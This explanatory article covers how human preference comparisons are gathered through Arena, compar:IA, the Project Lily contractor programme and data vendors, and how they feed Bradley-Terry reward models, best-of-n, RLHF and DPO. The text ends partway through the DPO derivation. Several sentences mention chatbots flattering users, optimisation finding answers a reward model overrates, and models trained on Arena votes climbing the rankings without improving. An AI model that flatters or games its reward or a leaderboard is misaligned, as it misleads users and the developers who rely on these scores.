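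OpenAI has trained on users' feedback at least twice. It used the flagged answers for GPT-4, and it used thumbs up and down as an extra reward in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew. Neither case shows whether OpenAI also trains on users' side-by-side choices or only uses them to compare versions of a model. The link to training is clearer for image generators. Midjourney shows several pictures for each prompt, and according to Lambert, companies like it fine-tune their models on which picture the user selects.

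Users also judge answers without pressing a button. Someone who replies "shorter, please" found the answer too long, and someone who asks the same question again in other words probably didn't get what they wanted. Software can also log what people do with an answer. The comparison site Arena, for example, says in its *Privacy Policy* that it collects data on whether visitors highlight or copy a response. These signals are far more plentiful than votes but harder to interpret. A person who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. A written correction carries more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and researchers have proposed ways to train on corrections, though these make data collection more complicated.

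Researchers outside the companies have much less access to such data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues built a browser plugin for people who want to donate their conversations. It records chats on supported websites, shows a banner while recording, and lets the user rate single answers or whole conversations with a thumbs up or down. The recordings stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete any of them. A program then tries to remove names, addresses and phone numbers, and the researchers publish the rest.

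The resulting collection held more than 2.3 million conversations in 2024, but it includes several large older datasets, and few people used the plugin. The plugin worked only on two types of chat page, both popular for open models, and not with products such as ChatGPT. Ten testers found it very easy to use. But their average rating for how often they used open models was only 2.7 on a scale from one (never) to five (all the time), so the plugin would have missed much of what they asked chatbots.

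### Arena

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public comparison site, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

A visitor to Arena's Battle mode types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site then reveals the models' names and picks two new models for the next round. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards its public rankings. Hiding the names keeps people from backing a model because they like the company behind it. Arena calculates the rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the results of many pairings into a score for each competitor. Visitors can also choose two models by name, or talk to just one. These modes don't affect the rankings, but Arena keeps the prompts and any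 votes for research.

Some of the anonymous models are unreleased. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, first appeared on the site as "Nano-Banana". Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an unreleased model stays on the site until it has enough votes for a stable score (at least 1,000) or until the developer withdraws it. Arena gives the result privately to the developer, who can test several variants this way before releasing one.

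Votes on Arena can therefore help improve models as well as rank them. Under the same rules, Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with their developers "to help them improve their models". In its *two year celebration* in April 2025, LMArena said it gave 20% of its data back to developers. Its privacy policy is broader, allowing it to pass prompts and votes to AI companies for "evaluating, improving, and developing their products", and adds that LMArena doesn't necessarily control how the companies use them.

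A developer could train on these votes, but Arena's documents don't show that any particular model was trained on them. The votes are also only partly on-policy, because at most one of the two answers comes from the model the developer is working on. At least one model in every battle has to be publicly available, so a developer can't compare two unreleased versions.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) describes research showing that some companies had collected far more Arena data than others, which the researchers considered an unfair advantage in the rankings. Arena's organisers replied that access to the data is good because it helps companies optimise for the preferences of millions of people, and that unequal amounts aren't necessarily unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo proposed releasing all of the data. The organisers were defending the use of votes to change models, which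 is a different purpose from ranking them. A model trained on the site's votes may rise in the rankings without getting better at anything else.

#### How many votes Arena has

Published vote totals for Arena differ widely. On 29 June 2026, Arena's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. On the same day, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported "more than 10 million" side-by-side evaluations. This is consistent with 82 million, but it may be a mix-up with the number of monthly visitors. Arena's own total is the better figure. That is about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because visitors who talk to a single model can't vote.

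Arena's own vote counts are hard to reconcile. In September 2025, LMArena's *New Product* reported over two million votes a month, but by early January 2026 LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* counted 50 million since May 2025. For both to be right, the site would have needed more than ten million votes a month that autumn, about twice its rate in the following half-year. Voting may have surged, or the company may have started counting more kinds of vote. The 50 million include votes on images, video and websites, so fewer than 50 million compared written answers.

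#### Who pays Arena

In September 2025 Arena began selling its AI Evaluations service. Customers get a delivery date, a detailed assessment of their models based on visitors' feedback, and samples of that feedback so they can check the result. By June 2026 the service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for the amount of testing they do, so the income is less predictable than a subscription. Investors nonetheless valued Arena at $3.1 billion when it raised $200 million in October 2026, as HedgeCo reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

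Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences, because Arena sells users' preferences to the AI labs. Based on its totals for January and June, Arena was collecting roughly five million votes a month, so its revenue was between one and two dollars per vote. Voters are not paid, but they can use the models for free, including some that nobody else can try yet.

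Arena has a conflict of interest because some of its paying customers are companies whose models it ranks. It has promised to evaluate all models by the same method, whether or not their developers pay, and it publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the rankings.

### compar:IA, the French government's arena

Most comparison data is in English, and developers rarely publish comparisons in other languages. French also made up only 0.16% of the text used to train Llama 2. The French government opened an arena in October 2024 to help fill the gap in French data. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the arena had collected over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. About 89% of the data was in French.

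Visitors don't need an account and only tick a box agreeing to the reuse of the data. The site suggests some prompts, but people write their own more than 94% of the time. They can continue the conversation with both models for as long as they like, react to individual messages, or vote on the conversation as a whole. The exercise is also meant to teach people about AI, so after the vote the site names the models and estimates how much energy each one used.

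Schools and universities use the site often, and a national platform for digital skills was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to it in 2026. This may be why science, technology and education account for nearly a third of the prompts. Health and law each account for between 3% and 4%. A model trained on these votes would learn more about explaining homework than about answering tenants' legal questions.

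Before publishing, the team has a language model check each conversation for personal or sensitive information. If it finds any, they leave out the whole conversation and its votes and reactions, which removes about 5% of conversations. Deleting only the names would keep more data, but a program can miss a name or distort the text, and the remaining details can still identify someone. Because the check can fail, anyone can report a conversation through a public form and have it removed by hand.

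On its website, compar:IA tells visitors that by giving a preference "you'll help improve the AI models". The data is released under the French government's standard open licence, but licence terms bar people from training on answers by proprietary models and some open ones. Of the 104 models on the site in February 2026, 29 were proprietary. If every model were equally likely to be picked, about 48% of comparisons would include at least one answer unusable for training, before counting the restricted open models. Developers can still reuse the prompts and use these votes to evaluate models.

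Most of the votes are also off-policy for any one developer, because the answers come from other developers' models. If the 104 models were drawn evenly, each would appear in about 2% of comparisons, or some 4,800 of the 250,000, and would nearly always be paired with another developer's model.

In October 2025, Termignon and colleagues surveyed everyone who had requested access to the data. Of the 25 people who replied, eight said they had used it for training. This is better evidence of training than Arena offers for any named model, but it doesn't show which models changed or how much. The team itself uses the votes for a public ranking, which it calls exploratory and educational.

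### Paid contractors and Project Lily

Companies that want particular kinds of judgement pay for them. For example, OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a September article on the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026).

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several of ChatGPT's answers. According to one guide, answers should be written in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid describing itself in human terms.

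Writing the summary first probably makes raters think about the request before they see polished answers. Their critiques explain their choices, which a click alone doesn't do. Raters also have less reason than users to reward flattery, because the answers aren't addressed to them, but they have to guess what the user meant and can't know whether the answer helped.

Of the four ways of collecting judgements, this one is the most clearly connected to training, because OpenAI runs the programme to change how ChatGPT responds. Cox doesn't explain how OpenAI uses the judgements to do this. It could train a reward model on the ratings or use the critiques to write better example answers.

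The contractors don't see usernames, but some tasks include a summary of what ChatGPT has remembered about the user, which can mention where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. OpenAI told Cox that a program called Privacy Filter removes personal information before the conversations reach contractors, but acknowledged that some can get through. OpenAI warns in its description of the program that it can miss uncommon identifiers and indirect references to people. The guides include an instruction to report any personal information contractors come across. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

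Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that nobody had hacked anything and that human ratings are a normal part of training. For Cornelißen, the news is the size of the programme and its use of real chats. But contractors for InstructGPT were already judging answers to real prompts from OpenAI's customers in 2022.

#### Buying comparisons in weekly batches

Many developers buy comparisons from specialised vendors. Lambert describes how a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, might run. The developer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in unusual cases. The vendor then delivers a batch every week for about six weeks. The developer uses the first batches to find where raters have misunderstood the task, and throws out a larger share of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the new data improving the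 model.

The schedule is tight because the data needs to be on-policy, meaning that raters compare answers from the current model. The developer has to keep that model running for the raters and train on each batch as it arrives, ideally in time for them to use the improved model for the next batch. If training falls behind, the contract continues anyway, and raters spend the last weeks comparing answers from a model that the developer no longer trusts. Postponing the work is also difficult because vendors book their staff weeks ahead, especially people who can judge mathematics or code.

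These comparisons are collected for training, but some are never used. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that wasn't used to train a final model. Some vendors have failed to deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal action. Vendors' standard contracts also often forbid publishing the data, so outsiders know little about this part of the process. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of their human comparisons and explained how they collected them.

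### Consent and pay

The smaller public projects ask for permission before they collect anything. compar:IA has users tick a box, and volunteers who installed the ShareLM plugin had to accept its terms and could see when it was recording. Arena treats using a model as an instruction to pass the user's data to that model's developer. It promises in its FAQ to remove identifying details from anything it shares, but in its privacy policy it reserves the right to publish data "including personal information" and advises people not to enter anything they wouldn't want made public. Arena is not intended for anyone under 18, but compar:IA is popular in schools.

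Chatbot companies usually train on users' chats unless users opt out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six American developers and found that all appeared to train on chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. According to Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, some of the six offered no way to opt out. Anthropic started using conversations with Claude for training in 2025 unless users opted out.

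Users may accept such terms without realising that a person could read their messages. Someone who works with the Project Lily prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. This could become a legal problem in Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that the company collecting people's data is responsible for informing them. On that reading, OpenAI would have to tell European users about the reviewers itself and couldn't leave this to the firms that employ the reviewers.

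Withdrawing consent is difficult. Don-Yehiya and colleagues let people request the removal of conversations they have donated, but warn that somebody has very likely downloaded an older copy of the dataset. Removing a record from a dataset also doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

Most people who make comparisons earn nothing from them. compar:IA doesn't offer badges or a ranking of its most active voters, which Termignon and colleagues take as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous interest. Paid judgements used to be very cheap. At the minimum wage, the choices for the Atari games in 2017 would have cost less than a cent each. Supplying human work to AI companies has since become a large industry. Sacra puts the annualised revenue of two suppliers, Mercor and Scale AI, at $2 billion and $1.5 billion respectively. This revenue comes from much more than comparisons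 and doesn't show how much raters earn.

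## How comparisons become a score

Suppose 100 people compare two letters asking a landlord to fix the heating, and 69 of them prefer the friendly letter A to the formal letter B. The votes show which letter is more popular, but they apply only to these exact texts. During training, a language model writes new answers, far too many for people to read. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, more than a million in total, just to test its reward models. One person judging an answer a minute for eight hours a day would need about six years to judge them all.

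Developers therefore use the reward model for this judging, which takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. Raters choose between two answers but don't score them, so developers need a formula that links scores to choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual formula is older than computers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to work out players' strengths from their results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. If s_A and s_B are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

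P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose letter A scores 1.2 and letter B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 gives a 69% chance that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.6 gives 83%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 6.2 and 5.4 also give 69%, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Developers can choose the zero point for convenience. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a good letter should score higher than a good poem.

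### How one vote moves the scores

A reward model starts with poor scores and improves by predicting raters' choices. The training program measures the error in each prediction, called the loss, as −log p. This is the same measure as in pretraining, but here p is the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 when the rater picks A and −log 0.31 = 1.17 when the rater picks B.

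The program then pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the formula gave to the choice the rater did not make. In this example the program moves each score by a tenth of that amount:

| Rater picks | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | New scores (A, B) | New chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | +0.31 | −0.31 | 1.231, 0.369 | 70% |
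| B | 1.17 | −0.69 | +0.69 | 1.131, 0.469 | 66% |

A surprising vote moves the scores more than twice as far as an expected one. If 69 people pick A and 31 pick B, the upward pushes on A's score total 69 × 0.31 = 21.4, and the downward pushes total 31 × 0.69 = 21.4. They cancel, so the gap between the two scores stays at 0.8, which is also the logarithm of the odds, log(69/31).

In most datasets, however, each pair gets only one final verdict, so the balance has to come from other pairs. The program changes scores by adjusting the reward model's parameters, which also changes the scores of similar answers. A vote for the friendly heating letter slightly raises the score of a friendly letter about a leaking roof, and a vote for a formal letter in another pair may lower it again. This is also why the reward model can score a letter that nobody has judged.

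### Scores for answers and ratings for whole models

An arena uses this formula to rate whole language models instead of single answers. A model's rating summarizes how it did across all the prompts visitors happened to type. If one model's rating is 0.8 higher than another's on this scale, it should win about 69% of their battles.

Giving each model a Bradley-Terry score is a much simpler calculation than training a reward model. The 104 models on the French arena compar:IA form 5,356 possible pairs, and Bradley-Terry describes them all with 103 numbers, since one model's score can be fixed at zero. But a developer can't use these scores to decide which of two answers is better, especially when the same model wrote both. A reward model can be used for this because it calculates a score from the text of each answer.

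### Turning a language model into a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started with a language model they had already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts and added a small layer that outputs a single number, the score. A language model normally turns a text into a long list of internal numbers and uses them to calculate probabilities for the next token. The added layer instead multiplies each internal number by a weight and sums the results. The weights start out random, so the scores are meaningless until training on comparisons makes them useful.

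A scoring model that starts as a language model doesn't have to learn to read from the comparisons. An experiment in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an idea of how much this helps. The researchers left Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 unchanged and trained only the scoring layer, using 10,000 comparisons. The resulting model picked the answer labelled better in 74% to 82% of test pairs, depending on the dataset. Llama evidently already represented much of what separates good answers from bad ones, and the scoring layer learned how to weigh it from the comparisons. But Meta had already post-trained this version of Llama, and another reward model, not people, had labelled the test pairs.

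### Testing a reward model

Developers set some comparisons aside before training. Afterwards, they check how often the reward model scores the rater's preferred answer higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

Even a perfect reward model would not always match raters' choices, because raters disagree. If 69% of people prefer the better answer in every pair, a perfect model will match only 69% of new votes. Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, only on Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It matched raters' choices 66.5% of the time, while raters matched one another 66.9% of the time. It did far better on easier pairs, preferring the original summary 97.2% of the time over a version in which the researchers had swapped people's roles.

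Accuracy also depends on who made the test. RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, covers chat, safety and reasoning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 95.1% on RewardBench, while the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.4%. On real choices by Chatbot Arena users, the older model scored 64.2% and the newer one 77.3%, a gap of about 13 points compared with about 1 point on RewardBench.

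Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* calls accuracy on such tests "a proxy for a proxy" because developers ultimately care about the language model they will train with the scores, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model.

### What more comparisons add

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, so the 56,000 extra comparisons raised accuracy by a little over three points.

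Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) contains a formula fitted to comparisons about helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10^11) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about one point, close to OpenAI's figure, and doubling the model's size adds only half a point. The formula did not carry over to OpenAI's summary comparisons, where accuracy changed abruptly between small and large models.

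By this formula, one more vote adds 0.015/D, so the gain shrinks as the collection grows. A developer with 80,000 comparisons gains about 0.00002 percentage points from the next one. With 8,000 comparisons, the gain is ten times as large but still too small to notice.

Developers mainly want to know how much better the answers become when they use the scores to select them, and Aouad and colleagues studied this question. They needed far more judgements than they could buy, so they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its choices, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers, and checked the picks against the large model's scores.

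The best achievable improvement grew very slowly, following the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In the idealised version of the theory, 500 times as many comparisons make the achievable gain only about 1.4 times as large. The reason is similar to why someone looking for tall people at random has to search much longer for each further gain in height. The tallest of 10 people is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the tallest of 100 about 2.5, and the tallest of 1,000 about 3.2.

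The growth stayed slow even when the researchers made the labels noisy enough to reverse about a third of them. With their smallest reward model, they couldn't tell whether the growth followed the logarithm of M or the square root of that logarithm, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human votes.

#### When more data does not help

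These curves may not hold if new comparisons are worse than the old ones. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing comparisons from public datasets, many of them labelled by language models. In an early experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their small starting set gave no improvement. A model trained on about 290,000 checked and filtered pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was roughly nine times as large. They trained their final models on 26 million filtered pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

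People did only a small part of the checking, but it was the most useful part. In one round, filtering by people raised the average test score by 2.3 points over the starting model, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The gain also depended heavily on the help people received. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 when they had full instructions, a search engine and other AI tools for checking facts and code. This suggests that quick, unaided votes are not enough, at least on these tests, many of which depend on correctness.

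The benefit of more data also depends on the kind of judgement being predicted, and extra votes from one group may do little to predict another group's taste. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more net upvotes as the winner. As the data grew, the models became steadily better at spotting answers with deliberate errors, and larger models also improved at recognising correct answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics. But predictions of subjective preferences, including those of Chatbot Arena users, showed no clear improvement. The researchers think this is because their models became less influenced by style, while many of the people and AI judges whose preferences were used in the tests liked longer or richer answers.

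Pukdee and colleagues' experiment with the scoring layer also suggests that accuracy depends on more than the number of pairs. Each of the four datasets supplied 10,000 pairs, yet accuracy varied by eight percentage points. The two lowest-scoring datasets concentrated on safety, while the test used general requests. Under the older formulas, raising accuracy by eight points would require doubling the data about eight times.

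Developers can also learn more from each judgement by choosing which answers to show. A common method is to generate several answers, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that generating a larger batch of answers makes the difference in quality easier to learn, but leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers. They recommend large batches when judgements are scarce and smaller ones when generating answers is the main expense.

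### Comparisons against ratings

If people rated single answers instead of comparing two, the Bradley-Terry formula would be unnecessary. Comparisons seemed to work better in early experiments, but it was hard to be sure because public datasets of ratings and of comparisons usually contained different prompts and answers.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ran a fairer test. For the same prompts and pairs of answers, paid raters marked each answer on a five-point scale and then said which was better and by how much. The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench:

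| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Weighting by strength meant multiplying the loss by one for "slightly better", two for "better" and three for "much better". This made comparisons about as useful as ratings, since the remaining difference of 0.3 points is too small to mean much on a test of 2,985 pairs. Combining comparisons and ratings worked best, and a further adjustment brought the score to 94.1.

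Comparisons captured some differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Raters also explained their choices in writing, but reward models trained to write such explanations before choosing did worse, with a score of 88.1.

Raters saw both answers while marking each one, so their marks may already have been partly comparisons, and the test did not fully separate the methods. A rater who sees one answer at a time might be less consistent. The team also discarded pairs on which raters strongly disagreed or their preferences nearly cancelled out, so the result applies to fairly clear cases.

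### What the formula assumes

Bradley-Terry assumes that one scale fits everybody, that choices are consistent, and that raters' errors are independent. Lambert notes that developers often justify using a single score with a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a single number can represent someone's preferences if those preferences obey certain rules, including consistency. In Lambert's view, people's preferences about AI answers break essentially all of these rules. These preferences change over time and with how a question is framed, and they involve many qualities at once.

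#### Different raters and circular preferences

Suppose half the raters choose the friendly letter 90% of the time, and the other half choose the formal one 90% of the time. The votes split evenly, so Bradley-Terry gives the letters equal scores, although almost nobody considers them equally good. More votes from the same mixture won't change this. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), votes on pairs alone can't reveal what groups of raters exist. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

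Preferences can also be circular. Readers might prefer letter A to letter B for its tone, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its detail. If the preferred letter in each pair gets 69% of the votes, A would have to score 0.8 above B, B 0.8 above C, and C 0.8 above A, which is impossible. The formula fits these votes best when all three letters have the same score, but it then predicts 50% for every pair instead of 69%.

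*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found circular patterns in Chatbot Arena votes, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, that were larger than chance would produce. No set of ratings can represent that part of the votes. Differences in how much raters notice can produce these patterns even if nobody's preferences are circular.

#### Differences that raters miss

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are similar in quality from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. People will split between two equally good letters. They may also split between two pieces of medical advice when one contains a dangerous dose that most readers overlook. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both splits count as evidence that the answers are about equally good.

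Uneven attention can put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is the best answer, B is second and C is last. Raters easily see that B is better than C but have trouble seeing A's advantages. With one choice of numbers, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, so the majority is right about every pair. Yet if all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because raters preferred it to C by such a wide margin.

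Collecting more votes of the same kind leaves this order unchanged. Xing proves that votes alone can't separate an answer's quality from how much attention raters paid and what they choose by default. When raters pay little attention, halving it also roughly quadruples the number of votes developers need to establish which answer is better. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people who used search engines and other tools gave much more useful judgements than people who only read the answers.

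#### Shared errors

If raters make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all misread the same instruction, or all trust a confident tone, more votes only reinforce the reward model's wrong score. One visitor who casts 50 votes for long answers counts as much as 50 people, unless the developer limits or reweights the votes. Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis assumes the choice of competitors to compare doesn't depend on their quality. This assumption fails when a developer deliberately pairs the best answer in a batch with the worst. Pukdee and colleagues show that the exact formula then generally no longer holds, though the scores still approximately preserve the ranking when batches are large.

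### What the scores mean when the assumptions fail

Training produces scores even when no set of scores can fit the votes exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores fit the real vote shares as closely as possible, with more weight given to pairs that appear more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons the developer chose to collect. In Xing's example, showing B against C only a fifth as often as the other pairs would give A the highest score again, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

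Pukdee and colleagues also tested this on artificial data. When the votes followed Bradley-Terry, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the votes did not follow it, the same increase cut the error from 10.2 to 6.6 points. By then the scores were close to their best possible values, so most of the remaining error came from the formula itself.

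Researchers have proposed many replacements. Some older extensions add a probability of a tie, and others use a separate set of scores for each group of raters. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) uses the votes to learn the curve that links score gaps to probabilities, and its method can treat a pair as tied when there are too few votes to rank it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces an answer's single score with a range of possible scores and a probability for each. For circular preferences, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) separates overall strength from the circular part. Nash learning doesn't give answers a single score. It treats training as a game between two models, and the goal is a model whose answers no rival's answers would usually beat.

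These methods solve some problems, but they can't recover a difference that raters never noticed, and they haven't clearly beaten the ordinary formula in practice. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, and the original version with the plain Bradley-Terry loss had the best average score. They caution that they tested only one family of models. They got much larger gains by keeping the formula and improving the comparisons used for training.

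## How the model is changed to give preferred answers

A reward model can score any answer. Developers can use the scores to choose among answers the language model has already written, or to adjust the language model's parameters so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. With direct preference optimization (DPO), they adjust the parameters directly from people's choices between answers.

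One small example can illustrate all of these methods. Suppose someone asks for a letter about broken heating, and the model can write only two letters. It writes a formal one 80% of the time and a friendly one 20% of the time. The reward model scores the formal letter 0 and the friendly letter 1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 means about 73% of raters prefer the friendly letter.

### Best-of-n

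The simplest method, best-of-n, does not change the model's parameters. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With n = 4, the user gets the formal letter only if all four answers are formal, which happens 0.8^4 = 41% of the time, so the chance of getting the friendly letter rises from 20% to 59%. With n = 10, it reaches 89%.

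Real models rarely write the same answer twice. If all the answers differ, the best of n has an n/(n + 1) chance of scoring higher than a new answer, because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest. That chance is 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. The benefit levels off as n grows, but the computing increases in proportion to n, and the developer has to repeat it for every question. Pukdee and colleagues note that a very large n can make answers worse, because the search starts to find answers that the reward model overrates.

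Developers can avoid generating several answers to every request by training the model on its own best answers. They collect its highest-scoring answers to many prompts and fine-tune it to imitate them, as Meta did for Llama 2. A single answer from the new model should then be about as good as the best of several from the old one. In its basic form, this training uses only the highest-scoring answers, so the model learns nothing from the others.

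### RLHF and the KL penalty

In RLHF, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then answers the next batch. According to Lambert, this often continues for thousands or millions of batches.

Which answers count as better depends on a baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular version of the method, has the model write several answers to each prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's score. If four answers score 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, the average is 0.3, and the adjusted scores are +0.9, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.8. The program then changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of every token in the first answer strongly and in the second slightly, and to lower the probability of the tokens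 in the other two.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains an extra network to predict the score. It also limits how far one batch can change the model.

If developers trained on scores alone, the model could drift a long way from where it started. They therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The full objective is to maximise

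average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the reward model's score, and π is the model in training. The reference model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The KL term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the new model writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The weight β sets the price of moving away. In words, the developer wants the highest average score after paying a charge for every departure from the starting model.

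If β = 0.5 in the example with the two letters, the unchanged model has an average score of 0.20 and no penalty. A model that always writes the friendly letter has an average score of 1, but its KL term is log(1/0.2) = 1.61, so its penalty is 0.80 and its score after the penalty is also 0.20. The best model writes the friendly letter about 65% of the time and scores 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41 after the penalty.

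This best model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). With β = 0.5, that is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the formal letter and 0.2 × e^2 = 1.48 for the friendly one, so the friendly letter's share is 1.48/2.28, or 65%. With β = 1, its share is 0.54/1.34, or about 40%. The model would then still write the formal letter more often, even though 73% of raters prefer the friendly one, because the stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its old probabilities.

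With β = 0.1, the friendly letter's share is above 99.9%, far from its starting share of 20%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for keeping the model close to its starting point. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model may collapse into giving one high-scoring answer over and over. A weak penalty also magnifies small differences in score. If the friendly letter scored only 0.1 more than the formal one, β = 0.5 would raise its share from 20% to 23%, but β = 0.01 would raise it to nearly 100%. An error of 0.1 in the reward model's score could therefore decide which letter the model almost always writes.

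The penalty also limits how much score the model can gain. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in Anthropic's 2022 experiments, the gain in score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling the gain therefore meant about four times the divergence.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers often subtract the penalty from each answer's score during training. At the best solution for β = 0.5, the friendly letter's score of 1 is reduced by 0.59 because its probability has risen from 20% to 65%. The formal letter's score of 0 is raised by 0.41 because its probability has fallen. Both letters end up at 0.41, so shifting probability from one to the other would not improve the result.

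Rafailov and colleagues realised that they could run this calculation backwards. If the scores determine the best model's probabilities, then the probabilities also reveal the scores. Their derivation has four steps:

1. The best model satisfies π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a real model nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt.
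2. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. An answer's score therefore depends on how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training.
3. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and it cancels.
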